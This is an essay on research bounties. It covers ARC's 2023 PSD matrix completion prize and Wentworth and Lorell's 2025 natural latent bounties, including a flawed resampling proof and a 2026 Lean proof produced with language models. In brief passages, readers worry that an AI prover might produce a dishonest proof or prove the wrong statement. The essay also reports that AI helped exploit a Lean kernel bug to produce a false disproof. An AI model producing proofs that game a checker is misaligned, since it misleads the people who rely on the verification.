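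They added that Christiano had seemed willing to accept polynomial dependence on ε if the running time was still about mn in typical cases. He later told everyone in the thread that he "pretty strongly" suspected the logarithmic version of Question 1 was not solvable. ARC would now award a prize for an algorithm that ran in time proportional to mn/ε and could distinguish matrices with no PSD completion from those with a completion whose smallest eigenvalue is at least ε times its largest. The algorithm could give either answer for matrices in between. A lower bound could still win a prize. Christiano did not state the size of the prize for the weaker algorithm.

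This restatement was much bigger than the one about the diagonal, but ARC put only the smaller change into the official text. Its page still specifies logarithmic dependence, so someone who read it without the comments could have spent weeks on a version that its author no longer believed in.

Another commenter thought Question 1 was even harder, "very likely NP-hard", which would mean that nobody should expect an efficient algorithm. The claim relied on a proof that, for any fixed k of 2 or more, it is NP-hard to decide whether a partial matrix has a PSD completion of rank at most k. (The rank is the number of dimensions needed to draw the arrows.) But Question 1 put no limit on the rank, and the commenter withdrew the claim after looking more closely at the proof, because the technique did not work for completions of full rank. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025)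 has since strengthened the hardness results for low-rank PSD completions, but it does not change what is known about Question 1.

In reply to the claim, ARC said that semidefinite programming, an existing set of methods, could already decide Question 1 in polynomial time, although far more slowly than nm. This depends on the permitted error. In *Polynomial Instances of the Positive Semidefinite and Euclidean Distance Matrix Completion Problems*, Laurent (2000) noted that nobody knew whether the exact problem even belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a "yes" given suitable evidence. So although the permitted error muddled the 2 × 2 example, it also made the question reasonable to ask.

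The offer was meant to last three months, until early August. Christiano kept it open until the end of September, but wrote that he did not expect any new submission to win and would not recommend that anyone start work. New people still took up the problem. The person who proposed the overlapping blocks understood that the bounty was "roughly closed", but had seen it still listed as active and spent only a couple of hours on the attempt. Another person reported making headway and asked whether the bounty was still active. Someone at ARC correctly replied that it was, but a person deciding whether to keep working needed Christiano's forecast more.

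### Three prizes of $500

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the results on 20 December 2023. It had received no complete solution to either question but paid $1,500 in partial credit. Elad Hazan received $500 for solving a related problem and pointing ARC to a paper. Bagchi and Stavrianos shared $500 for analysis in a comment, apparently their argument about precision. Shalev Ben-David received $500 for reducing the problem to computing the *gamma 2 norm*. This norm measures how short two sets of arrows can be if their dot products must reproduce a given matrix, so a fast way to compute it would help with completions.

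None of these contributions came close to meeting the condition for the $5,000 prize, but ARC had also promised to consider smaller prizes for anything that helped it solve the problem or realise that it should give up. An argument that the target is out of reach fits that description well. The offer did not specify amounts for the smaller prizes, and ARC did not explain why all three awards were the same size. In its 2026 contest on estimating the outputs of neural networks, ARC fixed some amounts for such help in advance. *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 in one phase and $20,000 in the next for the method that most improves ARC's understanding, separately from the prizes for high scores. ARC still chooses the winner at its discretion. Stavrianos went on to do research with ARC.

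ARC mainly concluded that the problems were hard and that it had probably not overlooked a simple solution. Christiano guessed that polynomial dependence on ε was possible, though challenging, and that logarithmic dependence was impossible.

By then the bounty's purpose had also changed. In early 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had hoped for an estimator whose estimate of vᵀAAᵀv would be a quadratic function of v that is never negative, like the true value, which is a sum of squares. To have this property, an estimator given only m entries of AAᵀ would have needed something very close to a PSD completion. ARC now expected this to be too hard to compute, and no longer expected the kind of estimator it wanted to have the property.

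A result by Neyman pointed to the same conclusion. If an estimator receives a proof that some quantity is non-negative for every input, it seems natural to require that its estimates then never fall below zero. Neyman proved that no fast estimator can meet both this requirement and ARC's others unless P = PP. P is the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. PP includes problems such as deciding whether most of a circuit's possible inputs make it output "yes". Hardly anyone expects the two classes to be equal.

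ARC settled for a weaker requirement, in which the estimate for a particular v must be non-negative once the estimator has been given a proof for that v. With X, Y and Z, the estimator could fill the gap with 0 at first. If someone then asked for the variance of X − 2Y + Z and supplied a proof that it cannot be negative, the estimator would have to revise its table. It would not have to account for every such combination in advance, as a PSD completion does.

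This is problem drift, and the contest helped cause it. ARC described the bounty as part of a year spent finding out which properties it needed, so the money it spent bought some of what it wanted. Nobody submitted a full solution, so we don't know how ARC would have felt about paying $5,000 for one in December. The search for the right properties continued, and *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) concluded that several further candidates "all seem inadequate in their current forms".

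### Angell's algorithms

Less than three weeks after the contest closed, Rico Angell (2024) offered algorithms for both questions in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*. The algorithms search for a certificate that no completion exists.

The ring of four quantities has such a certificate. Each variance has a weight of √2, each covariance of 0.9 a weight of −1, and the covariance of −0.9 a weight of +1. The weighted sum of the table, with each covariance counted twice because it appears twice, is about 5.66 − 7.2 = −1.54. Because the weights form a PSD matrix, this sum could not be negative if the table were PSD. The sum involves only known entries, so it stays negative however the gaps are filled, and no completion is PSD. *Sparse Cuts for the Positive Semidefinite Cone* (2026) expresses the general condition for a completion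 in terms of such weights.

Angell's algorithm starts with all weights at zero and adjusts them in rounds. A score combines the weighted sum with a penalty for weights that do not form a PSD matrix, and a negative score proves that no completion exists. Each round computes an approximate eigenvector of a matrix with only m nonzero entries, which takes at most about nm steps. By Angell's count, Question 1 needs roughly 1/ε rounds, so the total is the smaller of nm/ε and m/ε^1.5. For n = 1,000, m = 5,000 and ε = 0.001, this is about 160 million steps, ignoring constants. At ε = 0.000001 it is 5 trillion, far more than the billion steps of an ordinary matrix multiplication.

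The paper therefore does not meet ARC's original target, and says so at the outset. Angell suggests the results somewhat support ARC's doubts about logarithmic dependence, but a slow algorithm is not evidence that a faster one is impossible.

The comparison with Christiano's weaker target is closer, since the stated time for Question 1 matches his mn/ε, but the two define ε differently. Christiano's ε was a ratio of eigenvalues, while Angell defines it by the lowest score that any weights can reach. This definition causes a problem in the proof. Doubling all the weights doubles the score, so if any score is negative, there is no lowest one. The proof assumes that a lowest score exists in exactly the case where the matrix has no completion.

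The paper's answer to Question 2 avoids this difficulty because a completion always exists for that question. It defines ε as how far the known entries are from their correct values, and the number of rounds grows as 1/ε². Using the same measure to repair the answer to Question 1 would make the algorithm slower than Christiano's target at fine precision. In counting rounds, the paper also treats as constant a quantity that can grow with n, whereas ARC's notation left out only logarithms of n. The approach may well lead to the polynomial result that Christiano thought possible, but the paper does not show that it meets even the weaker target.

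Some people in the 2023 thread tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. One of them got a wrong solution to Question 1 and, after asking for a check, an apology and a statement that the problem was open. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full solution to either question, with or without AI.

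## The 2025 bounty on natural latents and its withdrawn proof

On 21 April 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell offered a $500 bounty on a conjecture about natural latents. They later published their own proof, closed the bounty and said they would take the money, but then learned that the proof was wrong. Language models, which had been no help with ARC's matrix problems in 2023, could write long formal proofs by the summer of 2026, and Lorell used them to prove a version of the conjecture.

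### Two kinds of natural latent

The bounty concerns two observed variables, A and B, and a latent Λ that is meant to capture what they have in common. Λ is a *stochastic* natural latent with error ε if each of these quantities is at most ε:

- I(A;B|Λ), the information that A and B still share once you know Λ
- I(A;Λ|B), the information that A adds about Λ once you know B
- I(B;Λ|A), the information that B adds about Λ once you know A

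The limit on I(A;B|Λ) is the mediation condition, and the limits on I(A;Λ|B) and I(B;Λ|A) are the redundancy conditions. A *deterministic* natural latent has the same mediation condition but stricter redundancy conditions: H(Λ|A) and H(Λ|B) must be at most ε, so either variable alone must nearly determine Λ. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, because once B is known, A can't add more information about Λ than the remaining uncertainty, H(Λ|B), and the same holds with A and B swapped.

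In the earlier example of a bag with two biased coins, A and B are two tosses of one coin drawn from the bag. The table lists the errors, in bits, of some possible latents.

| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy, given A | Redundancy, given B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin, by the stochastic definition | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| The coin, by the deterministic definition | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| A constant | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
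| A copy of A | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |

The coin is a stochastic natural latent with an error of 0.21 bits, but a poor deterministic one, since a single toss leaves a lot of doubt about which coin it was. A constant is a better deterministic latent. It explains nothing, but its value is never in doubt, and its largest error is 0.32 bits, about 1.5 times the stochastic latent's error.

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with error ε, a deterministic one exists with an error of "roughly" ε.

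They already knew this was true when all the errors are exactly zero. Suppose one coin is red and the other blue, and each result includes the colour. Either toss then identifies the coin, so the coin meets both definitions. A latent that also includes an unrelated toss meets only the stochastic definition, but you can drop the toss and keep the colour, which meets both. Whenever the errors are zero, the possible results fall into separate blocks like red and blue, and the name of the block is a deterministic natural latent.

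When small errors are allowed, it is harder to say which information to drop. One commenter on the bounty imagined 32 coins whose chances of heads rise in equal steps from 0 to 1, each labelled with a five-digit binary number. A and B are the numbers of heads in two batches of 200 tosses of one coin. Neighbouring coins differ by about 0.03 in their chance of heads, and a batch measures that chance with an error of about the same size. So a batch usually reveals the first digits of the label, but the last digit is mostly guesswork. If you delete the last digits, either batch will more reliably determine the remaining ones. But the two batches will then share some information that the shortened label doesn't explain, so the mediation error grows. A proof along these lines would have to show that there is always a way to shorten the label that keeps both errors small.

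Wentworth and Lorell wanted the result because deterministic natural latents are much easier to work with. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* shows that if two of them exist over the same variables, each approximately determines the other, so there is essentially only one. If the conjecture was true, Wentworth and Lorell could use the deterministic definition without losing any cases.

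### What $500 would buy

The authors said in the announcement that "roughly" allowed a bound of 2ε or 3ε, and that a much larger one might be a judgement call. The bound had to hold for every ε, not only small ones, and shrink to zero along with ε, although they might make an exception if the remaining error could be spread over many systems until it was negligible for each. Partial payment for a counterexample would be even more of a judgement call. They asked for about the same rigour as in their own earlier posts.

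The bound had to shrink to zero, which ruled out a trivial proof. A constant can always serve as the latent, and its only error is I(A;B), so the conjecture could be "proved" in a line if a large enough fixed error were allowed. The word "roughly" was vaguer, and someone with a proof for 20ε could not know whether it would earn $500, $50 or nothing. On 6 May, Wentworth and Lorell posted a companion bounty, *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*. Its solution would also earn this prize if its error bounds were "sufficiently reasonable", a phrase no more precise than "roughly".

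The authors gave a lot of advice in the comments, but some of it was wrong. When one person tried to build the new latent directly from the observed values, an author replied that this probably wouldn't work and recommended building it from Λ instead. He later agreed that he had been wrong in exactly the way the commenter had pointed out. The 2025 and 2026 proofs both end with a latent that is a function of the observed values. Other commenters looked for counterexamples but did not settle the question.

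### The authors' own proof

Wentworth and Lorell spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves, because it was holding up their other work. On 22 August 2025 they published a proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which officially closed the bounty. They announced on the bounty's page that they had solved the problem and would accept the $500 as a bonus. This may have been mostly a joke, since they had offered the money themselves.

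Their bound was 9ε, three times the largest figure they had called fine, and they didn't discuss whether it was close enough to "roughly ε". No one else was competing for the money by then, so nobody had a reason to object. But this was the only time they decided how large a constant could be, and they decided in favour of their own proof. If a stranger had sent them a correct proof for 9ε a week earlier, they could hardly have refused to pay.

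The proof begins by *resampling* the latent. You ignore the true value of Λ and draw a replacement, Λ′, using the probabilities of Λ's values given B. With the two coins, if the second toss is heads, you pick the heads-heavy coin with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Since you used only B, A gives no information about Λ′ beyond what B gives, and that redundancy error drops from 0.21 bits to zero. The other redundancy error, the information B gives about Λ′ beyond what A gives, rises from 0.21 to 0.33 bits, and the mediation error rises from 0 to 0.12.

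An earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), was supposed to show that this damage is always limited. It calls Λ a *redund* if A and B each give about as much information about Λ as both together. According to its main theorem, if both redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε, the redundancy error that remains after resampling is at most 9ε. Wentworth and Lorell applied the same theorem with the variables in different roles to get a limit of 9ε for the mediation error too.

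The rest of the argument turns Λ′ into a function of B. You keep the zero error at zero and adjust the latent until you can't reduce one of the two remaining errors without increasing the other. Wentworth and Lorell found that if two values of such a latent can both occur with the same value of B, they have exactly the same implications for B, so you can merge them without losing anything. Once you have merged all such values, each value of B can occur with only one value of the latent.

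A reader suggested an example in the comments. The temperature affects both whether your mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples, but you can't work out the exact temperature from either. An author replied that the merging would probably leave two values, one for the temperatures at which the mirror fogs and one for the rest. Another commenter added that the example works only if goose pimples appear at about the same temperatures as fog.

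### The step that failed

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had intended to try for the bounty, but Wentworth and Lorell closed it just before they started. Gillen and Harwood decided to work through the published proof instead and look for a better constant. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they recall finding a fatal flaw in the proof after about 20 hours, then spending several days making sure. They reported it in mid-October 2025.

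The flaw was in the theorem about resampling. The theorem's errors are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how badly one probability distribution approximates another. Unlike distances, these divergences can be small between P and Q and between Q and R, but very large between P and R. Wentworth and Lorell therefore tried to replace the divergence with a measure that behaves like a distance.

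They first noted that anyone can shrink all the errors together. If a new latent equals Λ with probability p and is otherwise blank, each of its errors is p times the corresponding error of Λ. A counterexample to the theorem would still be one after shrinking, so it seemed enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors. For tiny errors, they argued, the divergence is almost exactly twice the squared *Hellinger distance*, which compares the square roots of the probabilities and behaves like ordinary distance. The route between the two relevant distributions had three stages, each at most √(ε/2) long. Its total length was therefore at most 3√(ε/2), and doubling the square of that gives 9ε.

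The approximation works only when the ratio of each outcome's two probabilities is close to 1. Blanking out the latent makes both probabilities smaller but leaves their ratio unchanged. If an outcome is very unlikely under one distribution and a hundred times less likely under the other, the true divergence is more than twice the approximate one, and shrinking the divergence doesn't change that. In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, the authors first responded that the neglected term still goes to zero. It does, but the quantity they were estimating goes to zero at the same rate.

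A small example shows how much damage resampling can do. Two alarms, A and B, almost never ring. A rings only when B does, and then only half the time. Let w be the probability that both ring, which is also the probability that only B rings, and let Λ record whether A rang. The only error comes from uncertainty about A when B has rung. B rings with probability 2w, and there is then 1 bit of uncertainty about A, so the error is 2w bits.

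When Λ′ is resampled from B, it records silence if B was silent, and a fair coin toss decides what it records if B rang. With probability w/2, A is silent but Λ′ records a ring. Λ′ then shows that B rang, which had a probability of about w given only that A was silent. Learning this carries about log₂(1/w) bits of surprise, so the new error is roughly (w/2) × log₂(1/w) bits. That is about log₂(1/w)/4 times the original error of 2w. The factor is about 25 when w is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and it grows without limit as the alarms become rarer, so neither 9 nor any larger constant can repair the theorem.

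This example does not refute the conjecture, because Λ is already a good deterministic latent. A determines Λ exactly, and B leaves only 2w bits of uncertainty about it. In Lakatos's terms, the theorem about resampling was a guilty lemma, and its failure left open whether the conjecture could be proved another way.

Gillen and Harwood's counterexamples also put nearly all the probability on one outcome. The first exceeded a factor of 10, and with Lorell's help they found cases where the factor grows without limit. Ordinary computer arithmetic is unreliable with the tiny probabilities left for the other outcomes (around 10⁻⁹⁰ in one test), and one of the two spent a day looking for a numerical error before he doubted the proof. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases before publishing and dismissed them as numerical errors. Gillen and Harwood repeated the calculation with software that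 can keep as many digits as the user wants. That software had a bug that occasionally lost precision without warning, and they later switched to another program.

Wentworth and Lorell posted numbered updates as they checked the problem. By the third, they were more than 80% sure that the flaw was fatal for a large part of their theory. They then tried several repairs. On 31 October, Lorell published a proof that resampling preserves all three conditions if you measure the errors with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Neither distribution can give an outcome more than twice its average probability, so a nearly impossible ring can no longer cause a huge error. Each new error is at most five times the sum of the old ones.

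Lorell did not claim that restating the problem with a different measure rescued the original conjecture. He admitted that the new measure looked somewhat ad hoc, and he wanted a better reason for choosing it than that the proof worked.

### A ratio of about 1.82

Gillen and Harwood then worked on the conjecture themselves. In their January 2026 report, they had no general proof but a lot of numerical evidence. For each of many distributions of A and B, they searched by computer for the stochastic latent with the lowest total error and the deterministic latent with the lowest. If the conjecture were false, they would expect the ratio between the two totals to be very large for some distributions.

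When A and B each had two equally likely values, the ratio peaked at 1.81792. Other distributions with two values per variable gave no higher ratio. With three values each, the largest ratios were around 1.79, apart from a few that turned out to be failures of the search. Gillen and Harwood called this moderately strong evidence that the conjecture was true in general. They could not say much about larger systems, because the search got stuck more often as the number of values grew.

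In the smallest cases, the best deterministic latents were often simple. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* explains that a copy of one variable works well when A and B are strongly correlated, and a constant works well when they are nearly independent. One of these options therefore has an error no larger than the smallest of I(A;B), H(A|B) and H(B|A). The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent had at least a fixed fraction of that error.

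A commenter showed that this can't work in general. Let A and B be strings of 2k random bits, with the same first half and unrelated second halves. The shared half is a natural latent of either kind with zero error, while a constant and a copy each have an error of k bits. Anyone proving the general case would have to find something like the shared half, which could not occur in the small examples.

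Gillen and Harwood suggested that an automated theorem prover might crack the problem in the next year or two. It took seven months.

### 1771

Lorell announced the new proof on 11 August 2026, after about a month of experimenting with language models and Lean. It shows that for any A and B with finitely many values, some function of A and B is a deterministic latent whose three errors add up to at most 1771 times the total error of any stochastic latent. A year earlier, he and Wentworth thought they had a constant of 9.

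Lorell did not write the proof out in ordinary prose, and joked that it was unfit for even impolite company. He hadn't carefully studied how it worked. Using Lean let him skip that, which he described as both a drawback and a selling point. When someone asked why the problem had been so difficult, he said he had no idea and hoped that a simpler proof would explain it.

The new theorem bounds the sum of the errors, while the bounty bounded each error separately. If each stochastic error is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so the sum of the deterministic errors, and therefore each one, is at most 1771 × 3ε = 5313ε.

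This guarantee is useless for the coins. The stochastic errors add up to 0.42 bits, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 748 bits, while a constant has an error of only 0.32 bits. But suppose A and B are huge files that share a million bits, and a stochastic latent explains the overlap with a total error of 10 bits. The theorem then guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 17,710 bits, which is less than 2% of what the files share. Deterministic latents therefore can't get arbitrarily worse than stochastic ones as systems grow, which people had worried about after the resampling theorem failed.

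Under the April 2025 offer, the authors could have either paid an outsider for this proof or turned the outsider down. The bound holds for every ε and shrinks to zero with it, as the offer required, and the proof is far more rigorous than anything the authors had asked for. But nobody would ordinarily call 5313ε "roughly" ε, and it is about 1,800 times the largest bound that the authors had called fine. They had left much larger bounds to their own judgement, so the offer didn't exclude this one.

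Lorell made reducing the constant his first priority and expected its true value to be between 2 and 5. He did not say that he had won the bounty.

### Checking what Lean had checked

Readers of the announcement worried less about the proof's logic than about whether it proved the right statement. One warned that the AI might have proved something other than what Lorell intended, which happens even with simple proofs. Another asked two language models to compare the Lean file with the theorem, and they found nothing wrong. A third doubted that this check was very reliable, because a model that reads a dishonest proof might start behaving like the model that wrote it.

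Better evidence came from a person who had written the conjecture in Lean without AI, before Lorell's announcement. With a little code connecting the two versions, Lorell's files also proved this independent statement. This was a good test of whether the formal statement matched the conjecture, because two people who translate a problem separately are less likely to make the same mistake. The same person also ran the result through a stricter checking program designed to catch deliberate cheating. These checks were the closest the bounty came to having an outside judge.

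The extra checking was also sensible because Lean itself had recently accepted a false proof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, de Moura, describes how someone used AI in July to help produce a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture. The disproof exploited a bug in the part of Lean that verifies proofs, and it also got past an outdated version of an independent checker. The Lean developers posted a fix within an hour of the formal bug report, about two weeks before Lorell's announcement. Nothing suggests that Lorell's proof relied on the bug. A post on the Lean blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), advises readers to run some tests before they trust Lean code written by AI.

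A mistake about the statement did occur in an extension of the theorem. One commenter used GPT-5.6 to prove a similar bound for any number of observed variables, and was happy with the definitions after looking them over. The commenter then noticed that the proof covered *weak* natural latents, which you can estimate after removing any one variable, instead of the intended *strong* ones, which you can estimate from any single variable. For example, if three coins are rigged to show an even number of heads, you can work out how the first coin landed from any two of them, but not from the second coin alone.

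With two variables, the definitions are the same, because removing one leaves a single variable. Someone who generalised the original statement could therefore choose the wrong version without noticing, and Lean would accept a proof of it. The commenter soon corrected this and published bounds for weak latents, strong latents and everything in between.

### From 1771 to 96

Other people quickly improved the constant. One commenter, using Anthropic's model Claude Fable, reduced it to 698. An AI-written review confirmed the proof but noted that the main theorems in the file still used 1771, while the smaller constant appeared in a separate statement. Later work reduced the constant to 96, and its contributor expected it to reach single digits soon. Someone opened a prediction market on how low it would be by the end of September.

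The lower limit also moved. Lorell had estimated from numerical tests that the true constant C was about 1.838, close to the earlier figure of 1.82. A commenter doubted this and then published a Lean file showing that C must be at least 1.948. The numerical searches had therefore missed the worst cases, although the ratio does stay bounded, as they had suggested. According to the latest published figures, the best possible constant is between 1.948 and 96.

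With C = 96, the guarantee for each error is 288ε. Even the best possible constant would not bring this method within the 2ε or 3ε that the offer called fine, because 3 × 1.948 is about 5.8. A proof that each error is at most 3ε would have to deal with the errors separately or show that they can't all be large at once. The versions of the theorem for individual errors and for their sum imply each other if the constant is multiplied by three, but that factor can determine whether a proof qualifies for the bounty.

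People also disagreed about how much the constant matters. One commenter asked whether 500 would be any more useful than 1771, and got the reply that a nearly optimal bound would probably reveal why the theorem is true, while a proof of 500 would probably rely on steps that explain very little. Another contributor had spent many tokens on the problem but did not consider it especially important to the wider research programme. A year earlier, Wentworth and Lorell had expected the result to be foundational for basically all their work on natural latents. These views differ partly because they come from different people, but the goal had also changed. The 2025 offer asked for a proof, and now that a proof exists, the people working on the problem want one they can learn from.

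### Who was paid

Nobody appears to have received any of the $500. After learning of the flaw, Wentworth and Lorell added "Nope, nevermind" to their notice that the bounty was closed and that they would take the bonus. This withdrew their claim to the money but left it unclear whether the bounty was open again. A reader could reasonably assume it was, though they did not say so, invite new entries or confirm that the old terms still applied. The page with the failed proof now opens with a correction, but it still has a statement a few lines down that officially closes the bounty.

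This left potential entrants worse off than the people who found ARC's matrix bounty late, since someone at ARC answered when those people asked whether it was active. Anyone who solved the problem in early 2026 would have had to ask whether there was still a prize. When Gillen and Harwood wrote about their attempts that January, they referred to the "bounty conjecture" but did not mention the possibility of being paid for solving it.

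They don't seem to have received anything from the bounty for finding the flaw, either. The terms offered part of the prize for a counterexample to the conjecture, but they had found a counterexample to a lemma in a proof written after Wentworth and Lorell set the terms. It was still among the most valuable contributions, because it stopped Wentworth and Lorell from building the rest of their theory on a false result. Lorell thanked both finders by name when he announced the new proof. Harwood had separate funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body.

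## The 2025 bounty on maximal shared information

Wentworth and Lorell's companion bounty of 6 May 2025 was for a stronger conjecture. A natural latent has to explain everything two variables have in common, so many pairs have no good one. The new conjecture was that every pair still has a largest piece of shared information, which contains all the others.

### One redund that covers the rest

A redund Γ with error ε only has to meet the redundancy conditions for a stochastic natural latent. I(A;Γ|B) and I(B;Γ|A) must each be at most ε, which means that A and B each tell you nearly as much about Γ as both together. The authors had written these conditions as Kullback–Leibler divergences. A commenter derived the shorter mutual-information form, and an author confirmed it.

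The conjecture in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* fixes ε and asks for a single variable Ω, the maximal redund, with three properties:

- Ω is itself a redund.
- Once you know Ω, any redund Γ with error at most ε has almost no further information about A and B, so I(A,B;Γ|Ω) is small.
- A and B together nearly determine Ω, so H(Ω|A,B) is small.

The first and second conditions are each easy to satisfy alone. A constant is a perfect redund but captures nothing. A copy of A captures every redund, because once you know A, Γ can only add information about B, and the definition limits that to ε. But the copy is a good redund only if B nearly determines A.

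A proof with good enough bounds would also have settled the first bounty. Suppose A and B have a stochastic natural latent Λ. Since Λ is a redund, Ω contains nearly all of Λ's information about A and B, so Ω explains nearly everything A and B have in common. The uncertainty about Ω given A is H(Ω|A) = H(Ω|A,B) + I(B;Ω|A). Both terms are small, and the same holds with A and B swapped, so Ω is a deterministic natural latent.

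### The exact case

The proof is short when ε is zero. It uses a graph with a dot for each value of A and each value of B, and a line between two dots if those values can occur together. If a and b can occur together, an exact redund must have the same probabilities given a as given b, because both must match its probabilities given the pair. The probabilities are therefore the same throughout each connected group of dots, so the redund depends on the data only through the group they fall in, and the group's name can serve as Ω. With the red and blue coins, the groups are the two colours.

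The entropy of the group's name has been known since 1973 as the *Gács–Körner common information*. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* shows how fragile it is. Let A be a fair random bit and B a copy of it, except that 1% of the time a fresh random bit replaces the copy. All four combinations of values are possible, so there is only one group and its name carries no information. The common information drops from 1 bit to 0, although the mutual information only falls to 0.955 bits.

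A copy of A is still a redund with an error of about 0.045 bits, but the group's name contains none of the information in that copy. A proof for the approximate case would have to ignore some of the rare combinations without letting the resulting errors add up.

### Money for steps along the way

The bounty was $500 for a proof with "reasonable" error bounds. Its terms left "reasonable" partly to judgement, but errors of two or three times ε would definitely be enough. A proof that also settled the first bounty would earn another $500, and a counterexample might earn something under the same conditions as before.

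They also wanted people to share unfinished work. They said they "might" split the money, based on their view of each person's contribution, if a solution relied on a major intermediate step that someone else had posted. This was a weak incentive, because a person who posted a useful lemma would get nothing unless somebody finished the proof, and even then payment would depend on the authors' judgement. They could still win everything if they kept the lemma private. The authors didn't say whether they would split a payment for a counterexample in the same way.

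When the authors claimed the first bounty themselves in August 2025, they cut the second to $500. They left up the notice of the cut after their proof failed, so anyone who worked on the second problem that winter had to guess whether a proof would earn $500 or $1,000.

### What the comments clarified

Lorell posted a note to bounty hunters clarifying "approximately deterministic" after questions about its meaning came up twice. The phrase meant a small conditional entropy, as before. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* warns in a footnote that a small conditional entropy may not imply other readings of the phrase, such as that some exact function equals Ω with high probability. The announcement already included the formula, so the note did not change the problem.

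Another commenter found the diagram for the second condition hard to read and asked about the order of the quantifiers. The authors wanted one Ω that works for every Γ. If Ω could depend on Γ, you could usually choose Γ itself as Ω, and there would be little left to prove.

The same commenter suggested joining all the redunds into one long tuple and using that as Ω, and was about 30% confident that it would work. An author replied that this was the natural starting point and works in the exact case. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* gives a short argument for variables that A and B each determine exactly. Let Z be the one with the most entropy and Y any other. A and B each determine the pair (Z,Y) too, so the pair can't have more entropy than Z, and Z therefore determines Y.

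With approximate redunds, the tuple can be much worse than its parts. For example, a thousand redunds might each combine the colour of a coin with a different unrelated toss. Each redund has 1 bit of entropy given A and B, while the tuple has 1,000 bits. The author pointed out this problem and said that even a condensed tuple, which keeps only the relevant information, would have much more entropy than any single redund. Redundancy errors can add up similarly, and another commenter used this to look for a counterexample.

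### A thousand noisy bits

This commenter had run into much the same problem in other work and doubted it was tractable. They first suggested testing the conjecture numerically, then withdrew the suggestion after thinking of a case where the conjecture seemed to fail.

A fair random bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time share about 0.53 bits of information, and seeing the copy leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the original. The original is therefore a redund with an error of 0.47 bits. Suppose A consists of the originals from 1,000 independent pairs of this kind, and B consists of the copies. Each original is still a redund with an error of 0.47 bits, so Ω has to capture all 1,000 of them. If Ω is a copy of A, its error is 469 bits.

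A better-chosen Ω might keep the shared part of each bit and discard the rest. To rule this out, the commenter needed to show that you can't keep removing unshared information without losing shared information at a substantial rate. The commenter thought this was intuitively obvious but probably annoying to prove, and had not proved it. OpenAI's model o3 generated an attempted proof, which the commenter posted without checking.

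The sketch can be tested with a constant, which misses 1 bit of each original. That is about 2.1 times the permitted error of 0.47 bits, within the range that the authors had said would suffice. Redunds that mix several pairs can carry more than 1 bit. However, the hypercontractive inequality, a classical result about noisy bits, implies that a latent with T bits of information about such pairs has a redundancy error of at least pT, where p is the chance that a copy is wrong, however many pairs there are. At 10% noise, a redund with an error of 0.47 bits can therefore carry at most 4.7 bits, so the constant never misses more than ten times the permitted error. Adding more pairs, as the commenter proposed, can't defeat every multiple of ε if the noise stays at 10%.

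With less noise, the constant does much worse. If a copy is wrong only 0.1% of the time, each original is a redund with an error of 0.0114 bits, and the constant's error is 88 times as large. If errors of up to 10ε, or 0.114 bits, were acceptable, Ω could leave at most 0.114 bits of uncertainty about each original, so it would need at least 886 bits of information about the 1,000 pairs. By the same inequality, its redundancy error would be at least 0.886 bits, nearly eight times the limit.

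This supplies the missing step because it applies to every Ω. With low enough noise and enough pairs, the calculation rules out any fixed multiple of ε as a bound, and also any bound that shrinks to zero with ε and doesn't depend on the size of the system. The conjecture is therefore false in the form the authors wanted. Lorell's 2026 theorem is unaffected, since it limits the deterministic error only in proportion to the best stochastic error, which also adds up over these pairs.

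### Repairs from a solver

The commenter also suggested ways to restate the problem, such as letting the permitted error of Ω grow with the amount of information it shares. The commenter measured this amount as the entropy of Ω minus both H(Ω|A,B) and the larger of its two redundancy errors. In the example with 0.1% noise, a copy of A has 1,000 bits of entropy and an error of 11.4 bits, so about 1.1% of it is unshared. The same is true of a copy of one original, so under a proportional rule the copy of A would be as good a redund as any of those it has to cover.

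A broader version would judge every redund by the fraction of its entropy that is shared. In a footnote, the commenter proposed leaving unrelated noise out of the total entropy, so that attaching coin tosses to a good redund would not make it look bad.

Like the stretching condition for polyhedra, these changes address the step that failed, here the assumption that small errors stay small when you combine redunds. But the broader version has a loophole. Suppose A and B share 1,000 bits and A also has 10,000 private bits. A variable made of the shared bits and any ten private ones is 99% shared, so it would count as a redund. If Ω has to capture every such variable in full, it must include all the private bits, and only 9% of it is shared. The obvious fix is to let Ω miss a small proportion of each redund, which means changing the second condition as well as the first.

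The commenter also suggested restricting the conjecture to variables with a suitable structure, roughly a sparse hierarchy, guessing that the physical world mostly produces such variables. This is closer to Beta's retreat to convex polyhedra. The restricted conjecture might be enough for the authors' purposes, but someone would have to define the structure before anyone could prove or refute it.

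### A second counterexample and no verdict

Wentworth and Lorell do not appear to have answered the sketch, although they replied to several other comments. When a reader posted a possibly relevant impossibility result, one of the two explained that it didn't directly apply because a maximal redund needs to contain only the information that some other redund can hold, which may be less than all the redundancy in the data.

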